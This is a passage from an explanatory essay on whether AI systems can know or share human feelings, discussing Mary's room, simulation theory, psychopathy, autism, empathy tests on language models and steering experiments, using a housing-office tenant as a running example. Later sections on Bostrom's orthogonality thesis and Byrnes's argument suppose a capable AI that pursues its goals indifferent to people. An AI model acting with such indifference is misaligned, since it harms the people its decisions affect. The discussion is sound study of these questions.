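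If Jackson is right, a system that feels nothing is missing information about the tenant that no further text can supply. If Lewis is right, the system could have all the information and lack only the ability to imagine what her feeling is like. Lewis thought a person could conceivably gain that ability without the experience, through extremely precise brain surgery. By the same reasoning, an engineer might one day build it into a machine, although a machine that could imagine what anger feels like might no longer count as feeling nothing.

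Other philosophers say that Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. On their view, the machine could know the same fact about the tenant as her sister does, but could not think of it in the way that having the feeling makes possible.

### Using one's own mind as the model

Whether lacking the ability to imagine feelings matters depends on how people work out what others feel. According to *simulation theory*, they use their own minds as the model. Adam Smith's account of sympathy is an early version, and Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed the modern ones from 1986 onwards. Roughly, the officer imagines having the tenant's beliefs and wishes, lets his own mind respond to them, stops himself from acting on the response, and attributes it to her. He needs no theory of anger, just as an engineer testing a scale model in a wind tunnel does not need to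 solve the equations for air flow.

According to *theory theory*, people instead apply generalisations about minds, such as "people get angry when someone breaks a promise that he could have kept". The officer would predict the tenant's anger much as an astronomer predicts an eclipse. Programs based on appraisal theory also apply such generalisations.

Goldman supported simulation with a puzzle devised by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour late for their separate flights. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When surveyed, 96% of people said the man who had missed his plane by five minutes would be more upset. Goldman doubted that so many people had learned a rule about this, and thought they had imagined being each man. But a program can apply such a rule,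 like the near-miss effect that Ong and colleagues found in ratings of gamblers, without feeling any disappointment.

Only simulation theory requires the predictor to have feelings, and only for some predictions. A mind that never gets angry can't produce anger by taking on the tenant's beliefs, though it could still apply a generalisation about anger if it had learned one. Heal's version of simulation theory is mainly about reasoning. To predict what someone will conclude from certain premises, we reason from those premises ourselves. A system that feels nothing could use this method to work out that the tenant, having heard the office's promise, expected a phone call.

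Simulation theory is also a claim about people, and a machine might reach the same answers by another method. Its defenders can reply that the machine's generalisations came from people who did feel. When a situation is so new that nobody has written about it, a person can still imagine being in it, while the machine has only the nearest recorded cases. That is a reasonable worry about unusual tenants, though a person who simulates them also has trouble, because his mind may differ from theirs in the respect that matters. Many philosophers and psychologists now think that people combine simulation with generalisation.

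### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared such patients with people who feel pain normally. The two groups' ratings of painful situations described in words showed the same knowledge of what hurts, and the patients inferred pain from facial expressions about as readily as the comparison group did. If everyone judged pain in others purely by simulating it, the patients should have done badly.

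When video clips of painful events did not let viewers see or hear the injured person react, the patients rated the pain significantly lower than the comparison group did. Their ratings also varied more, and they were less upset by the clips. The patients' judgements of pain were strongly related to their general level of emotional empathy, but the comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues conclude that a person can perceive and empathise with pain without ever having felt it, but may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing, unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

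The results suggest that a machine might misjudge people who give no cues to their feelings, such as a tenant who signs the form without a word instead of writing a furious letter. But the patients are only a rough stand-in for a system that feels nothing. They lack one kind of sensation, but they know fear and grief as other people do and have spent their lives seeing others react to pain. The study also compared their ratings with those of other observers, so a lower rating was not necessarily less accurate.

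Danziger later scanned the brains of pain-insensitive patients and a comparison group as they watched other people in pain. *Walking a fine line* reports that the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two areas involved in the emotional side of pain, responded in both groups. According to the British Psychological Society, the comparison group seemed to simulate the pain in a more bodily way. Only in the patients were higher empathy scores associated with more activity in areas used to take another's perspective, which may mean that the patients were compensating. *Pain suffering and the self* describes similar results in people born without a limb. Their anterior insula still responded when they saw that limb in pain on someone else, although they seemed to understand the pain by inference. Activity in an emotional area doesn't prove that they felt anything in particular,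 but they evidently had more than a textbook definition of pain to draw on.

Other experiments have tested simulation in people who do feel pain, with mixed results. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* describes an experiment by Loggia and colleagues in which people found their own heat pain more intense and more unpleasant when they watched an actor receive painful heat, especially if they liked him. That fits the idea that people use the same processes for their own pain and for other people's. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, researchers gave 45 people a dummy painkilling gel on the right hand. The gel reduced the pain they felt in that hand, but they empathised just as much with pictures of injured right hands as with pictures of injured left hands. If they were simulating the pain, they do not seem to have used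 the sensations of the matching hand.

Commenting on the brain-scan study in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Marco Loggia pointed out that people often encounter feelings in others that they have never had themselves. He asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail.

### People who have been through it

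Having had a feeling isn't enough to know what others feel, though people who have been through a hardship are often more sympathetic to those going through it now. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) cite earlier findings that adults who once had acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and that people abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused. But Ruttan and her colleagues found an important exception in five studies of their own.

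One study took place at a polar plunge in Chicago, where people jump into icy water in March. The researchers randomly assigned 54 participants to answer questions either before their plunge or within a week after it. Everyone read about Pat, who joins a team, waits in the cold in his swimming trunks, decides he can't bear it and goes home. People who had already plunged felt less compassion and more contempt for Pat than those who were still waiting. The waiting group may have been unusually sympathetic, though, because they faced the same cold water as Pat and could still have backed out.

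In another study, researchers randomly assigned people to different stages of a tiring exam, then had them judge somebody who did poorly on it. Those who had finished were harsher than either those who hadn't started or those still working. This makes it less likely that dread beforehand explains the whole effect. The researchers also designed the study to check whether people who had finished were harsher only because they knew more about the task.

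The harshness applied only to people who failed to cope. Compared with people who had never faced the hardship, those who had got through it thought better of somebody who managed and worse of somebody who didn't. One of the studies, about an unemployed man, had 227 participants, according to Real Good Center's summary of the research. In a final study, people had to guess whether a teacher who had been bullied or one who never had would be kinder to a bullied student. Quartz's *The science of empathy* reports that they overwhelmingly chose the teacher who had been bullied.

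Ruttan and colleagues attribute the harshness to memory. A divorced woman can remember that her divorce was the worst time of her life, but she can't bring the distress back at will. She also knows she survived it, so divorce now seems easier to get through than it was. In Lewis's terms, she still has the facts but has lost much of her ability to imagine the experience. An officer who once lost a home could therefore be worse at judging the tenant's reaction than he expects, because he is relying on how losing a home seems to him now.

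These studies measured compassion and blame, and someone can know exactly how cold Pat was and still feel contempt for him. But the people who had endured a hardship underrated its difficulty, which is evidence against the assumption that past feeling guarantees present understanding. Current suffering does not guarantee compassion either. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people with complete spinal injuries scored lower on perspective-taking and empathic concern than uninjured people, and chronic pain was associated with a weaker inclination to help. Since researchers can't assign spinal injuries at random, it's hard to say which of the injured people's many difficulties was responsible.

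### Attention, care and know-how

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that empathic AI in medicine is either impossible or unethical. They define clinical empathy as imagining, guided by emotion, what a moment in a patient's life feels like or means to that patient. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, and they say their case does not depend on inner feelings. In their view, the patient has to feel understood, but the doctor need not feel any particular way.

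Montemayor and colleagues draw part of their argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A woman who says her head aches hasn't inferred the pain from watching herself wince. They reason from this that people can't be understanding one another by matching other people's expressions to inner states they have observed in themselves. Instead, a doctor finds himself resonating with the patient, and this guides what he imagines. They say a machine can only infer what the patient feels.

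The other part is about attention. When an anxious patient says that the headache "just kept coming back", a good doctor notices her tone because he wants to help her. In their view, a machine has no such motive, so it can pick out what matters only by accident. They add that patients hold back information until they sense that the doctor is attuned to them. A doctor's emotional response can therefore help him learn about the patient, as well as being a reaction to what he already knows.

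The point about Wittgenstein does not exclude a language model, which has no need to argue from its own case. It can apply what it has learned from other people's words. Nor are its successes obviously accidental, since the leading models in *CAREBench* mostly adjusted their appraisals to fit different people's readings of an event. And if an empathiser needs no particular felt state, feeling nothing can't be what disqualifies the machine. What remains is its lack of a motive to help, which concerns caring about the tenant more than knowing what she feels. (Montemayor and colleagues compare a machine with cognitive empathy alone to a psychopath.)

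They could answer that knowledge without care doesn't count as empathy, at least in a hospital. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* objects that this standard is higher than the usual one in health care, which is to understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding. AI could meet that usual standard. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* expects AI to recognise emotions well, but says that any reply claiming to share them is untruthful.

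In *What AI Can't Know*, the psychologist M. J. Crockett makes a related case from Buddhist ethics. Crockett argues that ethical wisdom belongs to living bodies and relationships, that people pass it on in person, and that nobody can program compassion. Crockett grants the appeal of a machine teacher that never loses its temper and can quote any sutra at any hour, but gives the example of an afternoon no chatbot could have shared, spent lying in the grass beside a teacher a few days before the teacher's heart surgery.

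Crockett calls this wisdom "ethical know-how", which is also the title of a set of lectures by the biologist Francisco Varela. Varela held that good people mostly respond well on the spot, without deducing what to do from principles. An experienced officer, for instance, might put down his pen when he sees the tenant hesitate over the form, before he could say why. *Reason v. Rule*, from the newsletter Unpopular Front, draws a similar lesson from Aristotle, who thought young people could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, because wisdom takes long experience of particular cases.

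A language model also learns from a vast number of cases without anyone writing down the rules, so it might acquire know-how that can't be reduced to rules. A stronger objection is that it has never lived through any of those cases or had anything to lose in them. *Why care resists coding* makes this point about medicine, describing care as resting on the vulnerability that carer and patient share. But it mainly criticizes systems that replace carers, and accepts AI that assists them as long as people remain responsible. Shared vulnerability may well explain why the officer puts down his pen, but someone with no stake in the matter might still notice the hesitation and draw the right conclusion from it.

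### Anger as a judgement

The critics mostly assume that a system without feelings would also lack emotions. In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) rejects the "naïve argument" that machines cannot have emotions because emotions require the capacity to feel and machines cannot feel. He considers this too hasty. As a counterexample, he imagines Carlos, who after long practice of breathing exercises can remove almost all the feeling and bodily tension of anger. Carlos still judges that someone has wronged him, and he may act on that judgement later. Vaidya concludes that the judgement is the core of anger and that the feeling is optional.

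Vaidya quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of the beliefs that make up anger: that someone has damaged me or something close to me, that the damage is significant, that the person did it willingly, and that it would be right to punish them. These beliefs closely resemble the appraisals that programs compute. If anger consists of these beliefs, a machine that could make such judgements could be angry at the housing office without feeling anything, though Vaidya thinks making them would take general intelligence.

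One objection is that Carlos has a slightly different emotion every time his heart slows. Vaidya answers that there would then be an absurd number of kinds of anger. Another objection is that fear doesn't require a judgement of danger, since someone can be afraid on a bridge she judges to be perfectly safe. Vaidya says she has only the feeling of fear, not the emotion, but few people in her position would agree.

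A more serious problem is that the naïve argument requires only the capacity to feel. Carlos has that capacity and uses his breathing exercises to control it. His case shows that someone who has felt anger can stay angry after the feeling has gone, but it doesn't show that something that has never felt anything can be angry.

Vaidya's account may still help explain how a system could know another person's anger. If the tenant's anger consists mainly of the judgement that the office knowingly broke its promise, a system that represents this judgement correctly grasps most of her anger. It would grasp much less of what it is to miss her sister. Vaidya thinks rage depends on feeling, and he classes sympathy, empathy and compassion as essentially feelings. On his view, a machine could be angry on the tenant's behalf but could not feel compassion for her.

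### What a decision-maker needs to know

Mary's situation helps to separate three things that the office might know about the tenant.

- *Which feeling she has:* whether she is angry, sad or relieved.
- *How it compares with others:* whether it is stronger than she would feel about the nearby flat, and whether it is closer to humiliation or to annoyance.
- *What it is like:* for feelings, the equivalent of what Mary learns about red when she leaves her room.

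Mary knew which colours people were seeing, and how the colours compared, before she had seen any herself. The argument that a machine can't know what others feel leaves out this kind of knowledge, because it assumes that knowing what someone feels always means knowing what the feeling is like. Vaidya says that Mary, while still in her room, understands the word "blue" incompletely, as someone can understand the number two without knowing that it is the square root of four. Nagel hoped that people might one day describe the structure of an experience to those who could never have it, so that a person blind from birth could learn something of what seeing is like.

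To choose between the flats, the office needs to know which feelings each would cause and how they compare. Suppose two officials agree that the distant flat would make the tenant much angrier than the near one, that consulting her first would halve the anger, and that she would give up £80 a month to avoid the anger that remained. They have the same reasons to choose the same flat, even if only one of them has ever been angry.

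The office needs to know the price, in rent, that this tenant would put on loneliness. An official who was once lonely himself could misjudge it by remembering loneliness as easier to bear than it was. Her own answer is better evidence, as are reports from people who have made the same kind of move.

Other tasks may require more than a correct choice. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes care assistants, which may only need to be helpful, from mental health therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where many researchers think patients need to feel that somebody is genuinely motivated to help them.

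Even for the office, knowing what a feeling is like could matter indirectly, if it helps people compare feelings correctly when they have little other evidence. The patients who could not feel pain gave low ratings when nobody in the video reacted. A model might likewise underestimate the feelings of tenants who accept a move without comment. If follow-up checks show larger errors for these tenants than for those who complain, staff should ring quiet tenants before deciding.

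## Does intelligence bring empathy with it?

Suppose the office buys a system that forecasts the tenant's feelings perfectly. The system could still ignore those feelings when it assigns the flats. Some people think a more intelligent system would come to care about her, while others expect machines to remain indifferent however intelligent they become. Their dispute involves three separate claims: that intelligence without empathy is possible, that it occurs in human beings, and that we should expect it in AI. Even if some intelligent people lack empathy, for instance, that would be weak evidence about machines, which develop very differently.

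Intelligence probably brings cognitive empathy with it, at least in a system that deals with people. A program that has to fill a flat by Monday does better if it can predict which tenants will appeal. Sharing their feelings or caring about them may not help it, so it is harder to see why intelligence would bring those too.

### Could a very intelligent mind be indifferent?

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In a passage on Hume Texts Online, he says a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It can rest on a false belief about what exists, as when an officer fears the tenant because he wrongly thinks she has a knife. It can also lead someone to choose means that won't work, as when he tries to calm her by ignoring her letters. An officer who makes neither mistake and simply doesn't mind her misery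 has not reasoned badly. Hume held that someone could, without any failure of reasoning, "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought the same of ruining oneself to spare a stranger slight discomfort, so he was not arguing that selfishness is rational. He thought people are full of sympathy, but that it comes from their nature rather than their reasoning.

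Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to machines. His *orthogonality thesis* is that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. In terms of the expected-utility rule, a system can keep improving its probability estimates without changing its utility function. The thesis allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system, which could not hold a complicated goal, or a system with the goal of being unintelligent, which would not stay intelligent for long.

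Some philosophers reject this view because they think moral truths motivate anyone who understands them. If they are right, a system that learned enough would eventually understand that it is wrong to treat the tenant as if her feelings didn't matter, and this would motivate it to treat her differently. Many combinations of high intelligence and callous goals would then be impossible.

Bostrom answers that his thesis could hold even if such truths exist. A system might be superb at working out how to achieve its goals but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral truths. Or it might grasp them and feel some pull, but have a stronger desire for something else. The objection is also difficult to test. If someone says that breaking the promise was wrong but shows no reluctance to do it again, the objection's defenders can say that he doesn't really grasp the wrongness and only knows what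 other people call wrong. That may be a reasonable view of understanding, but a system that plans brilliantly and lacks this deeper understanding could still do the tenant a great deal of harm.

So intelligence without concern seems possible, in the sense of intelligence that matters for what a machine can do. But Bostrom's thesis equally allows a superintelligent system that is devoted to tenants, and it is not evidence about which kind anyone is likely to build.

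### Brain injuries that affect one kind of empathy

Researchers have studied people with brain damage to find out whether one kind of empathy can fail while another survives. Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry (2009) tested 34 healthy people and 30 patients in *Two systems for empathy*. Eleven of the patients had injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the front of the brain. Eight had injuries to the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side, and the other 11 had damage outside the frontal lobes.

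Everyone answered a questionnaire about their own empathy. They also read eight stories. In one, a person moves an object that someone else has put away, not knowing that the other person is watching through the door. To say what the mover thinks the other person believes, a reader has to track a belief about a belief. In a third task, people looked at 52 photographs of eyes and chose which of two words described the emotion in each.

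Patients with ventromedial damage did badly on the stories and reported little perspective-taking, but they recognised emotions from the eyes normally. Patients with inferior frontal damage followed the stories but were worse at recognising emotions from the eyes, and the researchers report that their emotional empathy was lower too. This pattern is called a *double dissociation*. It is more convincing than a deficit in one group on one test, because that test might simply have been harder.

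The study gives less support to the idea that someone can recognise feelings clearly and stay unmoved. The patients low in emotional empathy were also worse at recognising emotions. The researchers calculated emotional empathy by averaging two scales, one for concern about others and one for the respondent's own distress in tense situations. The groups did not differ significantly on concern alone, and the printed average for patients with inferior frontal damage was slightly higher than for healthy people (6.3 against 6.0), which is hard to reconcile with a loss of caring. The groups were small, the patients rated themselves, and Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues accept that the two systems may partly overlap.

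### Psychopathy and the difference between can't and don't

Psychopathy comes closer to the case people have in mind. It is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, shallow emotion and often a long record of antisocial behaviour. People often imagine that a psychopath understands his victims perfectly but feels nothing for them.

Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes how Harma Meffert and colleagues tested the second half of this account. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 comparison participants while everyone watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The participants first watched as they would watch any film, then watched again with instructions to feel what one of the actors was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched and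 slapped the participants' hands in the scanner to find out which brain areas responded when they had these experiences themselves.

During the first viewing, those areas responded less in the offenders than in the comparison group. When the researchers told everyone to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert and colleagues conclude that people with psychopathy may be less inclined to empathise but still largely able to. They suggest this could explain how the same person can charm someone and later hurt them without a qualm, but they did not show that psychopathic people switch their empathy on and off in daily life.

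A larger study from the same year casts doubt on how complete the ability is. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The 37 men with high psychopathy scores showed a typical response in brain areas associated with pain when they imagined the accidents happening to themselves, but an atypical response when they imagined them happening to someone else. The higher a man scored on the callous and unemotional traits, the less his amygdala and insula, two of these areas, responded.

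The two results may be compatible, because the instructions differed. Meffert's participants had to try to *feel* what the actor felt, while Decety's had to imagine an accident happening to another person, which someone can do without feeling anything. Neither team could tell from brain activity alone what anyone felt.

The evidence about understanding is similar. According to *Rational, emotional, or both*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that require them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks that allow it without requiring it. Some experiments have also found them less accurate at judging fear, happiness and sadness, so the image of them as flawless readers of other people's minds is partly fictional.

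People of ordinary intelligence can still be callous. The men with high psychopathy scores in the study by Decety and colleagues had an average IQ of 103. The researchers matched their groups on IQ, so the study can't show whether more intelligent people are more or less callous. Callous people don't seem to be ignorant of morality either. Larsen cites reviews that found only subtle and unreliable differences between the moral judgements of psychopathic people and everyone else's. Anyone who thinks that grasping a moral truth motivates a person to act on it has to say that psychopathic people make the right moral judgements without grasping the truths behind them.

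A housing officer who can't imagine the tenant's anger needs somebody to tell him about it, while one who can but never bothers might only need a form where he has to describe it. The form wouldn't improve the office's results if he then ignored what he had written.

### Autism and misunderstanding in both directions

Describing both autism and psychopathy as a "lack of empathy" is common but misleading. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compares how 19 offenders with strong psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and 19 other men responded to emotional faces and to the sounds of laughter and crying. Brain areas involved in bodily movement and sensation responded less in the offenders to almost every expression. The autistic men's responses differed less from the comparison group's, and only for some emotions. According to the same paper, marked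 antisocial behaviour goes with psychopathy and not with autism.

Instructions seem to matter in autism too. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brains can respond fairly normally to others' experiences when an experimenter encourages them to empathise. Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2* reports that autistic people infer others' states better when they have a reason to pay attention, for example when looking at relatives instead of strangers.

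The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, questioned what such research measures. In 2012 he argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to understand, but researchers usually assign the fault to the autistic one. He called this the "double empathy problem". A test in which autistic people label non-autistic people's facial expressions measures how well one group reads the other. Non-autistic people may be just as bad at reading autistic people. If the tenant were autistic and spoke about the move in a flat voice without making eye contact, the officer might record that she didn't mind.

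Milton's argument implies that a low score on such a test is poor evidence that someone is generally unable to understand others, and no evidence that they don't care. It does not show that autistic and non-autistic people understand others equally well in every situation.

### What should we expect of AI?

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, writing in The Conversation, thinks today's AI resembles a psychopath. She defines empathy much as Coplan does, and argues that AI can't meet the definition because it doesn't know what it is like to feel anything. It can still recognise emotions from faces, voices and words, imitate empathy, and use these abilities to influence people. Her examples include systems that keep drivers calm, make employees more productive or sell a product.

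One important difference, which Misselhorn identifies, is that psychopaths choose their own purposes while designers choose the machine's. Another is that the psychopathic offenders in Meffert's study had feelings and could apparently engage them on request, while a machine that feels nothing has none to engage. Such a machine also has no grudges, boredom or wish to dominate anyone, unless its training has given it something that works like these. Nerantzi (2025), in *All AIs are Psychopaths*, examines the comparison in detail and counts the absence of moral emotions among the things that AI agents and psychopaths share. That absence is not enough to predict how a machine will behave, because a system without concern to guide it pursues whatever else it has been trained to pursue, which may be anything from filling flats to keeping tenants happy.

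Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect an intelligent AI to be indifferent to people. On his account, much of the human brain learns from experience, while a smaller part contains innate circuits that determine what a person finds pleasant or unpleasant. Evolution gave those circuits social drives, which make another person's distress bad to witness and their approval good to have. Children with these drives usually grow up to care about people, while a child with unusual drives may learn just as much about the world and grow up callous. Byrnes argues that an AI learning from rewards for, say, filling flats would have no equivalent of these drives, and that making it more intelligent would only make it better at filling flats.

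Nobody has yet identified all the circuits Byrnes proposes, but his argument requires only that concern for others has a specific cause, which an engineer who doesn't know about it is unlikely to reproduce by accident. He is thinking mainly of future systems that learn from reward in the way he believes brains do. He accepts that language models are different, because they first learn by imitating people.

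The best reply to him is based on that imitation. A language model learns to continue text written mostly by people with social drives, including letters of condolence, complaints on a neighbour's behalf and arguments about what they owed to strangers. It also learns from the text of swindlers and bullies. In the next stage, people or other models compare its answers, and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. If the raters consistently prefer letters that acknowledge the broken promise, the model will write more letters like that. It then has, without any innate drive, a disposition that humans acquire partly through their social drives.

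*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites recent experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues on *steering*, in which researchers change a model's internal numbers while it is working. When they altered the numbers that represent emotion concepts, the model's behaviour changed. The same representations track the emotions of any character in the text, not only those the model expresses as its own. A model could therefore represent the tenant's anger and write differently because of it. Empathic concern requires this kind of causal link from her feelings to the model's behaviour. It also requires that the change benefit her, and whether it does depends on what the training rewarded.

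Feedback is an unreliable way to reward empathy for the people a decision affects. Raters see an answer but not what happens to anyone afterwards, so they may prefer a warm letter about a bad flat to a blunt one about a good flat. The rater is also usually the person who asked for the answer, or a stand-in for them. When a housing office uses the model, the tenant has no part in the conversation. A model can therefore become very considerate towards its users without developing much concern for the people they make decisions about.

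It is therefore reasonable to expect a language model to be neither a psychopath nor a friend to the tenant. How it treats her will depend more on its developers' training and the office's instructions than on how intelligent it is. The comparison to a psychopath is more worrying for systems that learn mainly from whether they complete a task, because their training need not include anything about her.

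### Giving the models an empathy questionnaire

One way to check is to give language models the tests psychologists give people. Williams and Rosman did this with 11 models between June and November 2024 for *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025). Their results for the three strongest models appear below, alongside previously published figures for people.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
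|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why story characters say what they say (out of 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 (eight-year-olds) |
| Choosing the emotion that fits a situation (share correct) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (psychology students) |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | about 44.5 (psychology students) |

The stories involve white lies, double bluffs and similar tricks, and all three models got full marks. The best human group on that test were eight-year-olds, so the result does not show that the models understood the stories better than adults. The second test compared the models with students, which is fairer, and only GPT-4o was clearly ahead. The models were erratic at recognising emotions from photographs. GPT-4o identified 94% of the happy expressions, and Gemini only 6%.

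Williams and Rosman conclude that the models are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy. The second conclusion rests entirely on the Toronto questionnaire, in which people rate how often each of 16 statements is true of them. Half the statements describe empathy, such as getting upset when somebody is treated disrespectfully. The other half describe indifference, such as not being interested in how others feel, and the standard scoring reverses those answers. Each answer earns from 0 to 4 points, so a respondent who answered "never" to all 16 would score 32. That is more than twice GPT-4o's score, and five of the smaller or older models scored 0. Under the standard scoring, a model could score 0 only by answering "never" to every empathy statement and "always" to every indifference statement. It seems more likely that refusals counted as zeros, or that the researchers scored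 the answers in some other way.

Affective empathy would be hard to measure in a model even with a correctly scored questionnaire. When a student reports that other people's excitement makes her excited, she is describing something that has happened to her many times. Developers train many models to say that they have no feelings, and such a model will score low whether or not anything in it resembles a shared feeling. If the developer changed the training, the model could score 60 without treating anyone differently.

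Martorell and Bianchi tested what such answers measure, though they used single ratings instead of an empathy questionnaire. They trained linear probes to read wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from the internal numbers of eight models. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and, after every turn, asked it questions such as how happy it was on a scale from 0 to 9.

The answers had little to do with the state they were supposed to report. Of the four states, only wellbeing showed a consistent correlation between the rating and the probe's reading before the question, and it was weak. Across all four states, where the relationship was significant and positive, the earlier reading explained on average 2% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading taken after the question, as the model began to answer, explained nearly 14%. Asking the question had changed the state,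 but a question about the length of the previous answer changed the readings just as much, so the effect did not come from any special sensitivity to questions about feelings.

When the researchers steered a model towards happiness, its rating of its own happiness usually went up, so the ratings were not random. But a rating was often more closely related to the probe for a different state than to the probe for the state being rated, and the models' ratings of themselves resembled their ratings of the user. In the conversations, the researchers tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the probes may measure the emotion a model expresses rather than any emotion it has. Neither limitation makes a model's answers to an empathy questionnaire more trustworthy.

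The tenant's own statement is the usual check on forecasts of what she feels, and there are reasons to trust it more than a model's statement that her feelings move it. Her statement can be compared with her tears, her appeal against the decision and what she tells her sister, and nobody has trained her to give a particular answer. It is still imperfect evidence, because people's answers change with the wording of a question, and stating an emotion can alter it. The office would learn more about whether her feelings affect a model by changing the information it is given about them and seeing whether its recommendation changes than by asking it.

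### Does a good decision need feeling?

If machines have no affective empathy, their decisions could be much worse for it, judging by a patient the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). The patient, Elliot, had lost part of his frontal lobes, mostly in the ventromedial area, when a tumour was removed. He remained intelligent, had a good memory and could describe sensible ways to handle a social problem. But in his own life he made one disastrous choice after another, lost his job and his savings, and talked about it all without distress. He told Damasio that subjects that had once stirred him no longer did. After listing several good options in one test, he said he still wouldn't know which to choose.

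Damasio concluded that emotions help people decide by marking some options as bad before people have thought them through. He and his colleagues tested this with a card game. Two packs paid $100 a card but occasionally cost so much that the player lost money overall, and two paid $50 a card and left the player in profit. Healthy players drifted towards the $50 packs and began to sweat slightly before reaching for the $100 packs, but patients like Elliot did neither.

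Later work by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah complicates this explanation. In the original game, the bad packs begin with a run of wins, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. Their problem may have been difficulty revising a first impression rather than the lack of a warning from the body.

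Damasio's patients are also an imperfect guide to machines. They had lost feelings about their own futures, and nobody had selected them for a loss of empathy. A person whose brain evolved to use emotion may be helpless without it, while a program can compare options with a utility function. But for machines too, knowing all the facts doesn't settle which option is better, because something has to give those facts weight. Damasio has since proposed doing this by building machines with needs of their own.

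The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that affective empathy often leads people to give options the wrong weight. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight, which illuminates one person and leaves everybody else in the dark. We share the feelings of people who are nearby, attractive or like ourselves more readily than those of strangers, and we cannot feel a thousand times worse for a thousand people. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants could move Sheri, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, ahead of children who needed treatment more or had waited longer for it. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her ahead, compared with almost three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

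A housing officer who has just watched a tenant cry at his desk may give her the flat near her sister, while a family of five on the waiting list, whom he has never met, spends another winter in two rooms. A system that doesn't share her distress won't make that mistake for that reason, but it could make it for others, for instance if it gives the most weight to whoever writes the longest letters.

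Bloom wants people to act from what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about others' welfare and then reasoning about how to improve it. His argument shows that a machine might not need affective empathy, but he still relies on something very like empathic concern. A system without that concern would have no more reason to help a thousand people than to help one.

In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), the Kantian philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that a moral agent is someone who takes other people's interests as reasons to act, and that this need not start from shared feeling. As evidence, she contrasts psychopathic people with autistic people, many of whom are highly conscientious even though, on the account she accepted, they have difficulty with empathy. These conscientious people work out what they owe to others and do it because they think it is right.

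Kennett's evidence has held up less well than her argument. If Milton is right that the difficulty is partly one of mutual misunderstanding, conscientious autistic people may have had more empathy than the tests suggested. Critics such as Victoria McGeer add that caring about doing the right thing is itself a kind of feeling. Kennett can accept that, provided the feeling is respect for what is right and not a copy of someone else's distress.

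Her position is also less reassuring about AI than it might seem. By reason she means the ability to recognise that another person's interests count. Bostrom's intelligent machine needs only the ability to achieve its goals, and making it better at planning would not make it recognise that other people's interests count. But her argument suggests that an officer could have treated the tenant properly without feeling any of the tenant's anger. The office had promised the tenant a say, and an officer who took promises seriously would have rung her before choosing the flat.

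## Could a machine be built to be moved by what others feel?

A machine can be moved by the tenant's feelings only if they affect U in the expected-utility rule as well as P. Researchers have proposed several ways to design this in, and others have looked for something similar in language models that nobody designed to have it.

### Machines with needs of their own

Living things have to keep conditions such as their temperature and energy within certain limits, a process called *homeostasis*. Antonio Damasio, who described the patient Elliot, thinks feelings arise from it. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal could starve. In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots on the same principle, out of soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot could come to harm and would have to keep itself intact, so events could be good or bad *for it*.

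Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and colleagues extended the idea to empathy in "Preventing Antisocial Robots" (2023). They argued that machines which only recognise or act out emotions will tend to behave like sociopaths, and that a machine must itself be vulnerable before it can fully empathise. Both papers are proposals, and neither reports a working robot. Vulnerability alone gives a machine a reason to look after itself but not other people, so something more has to connect it to them.

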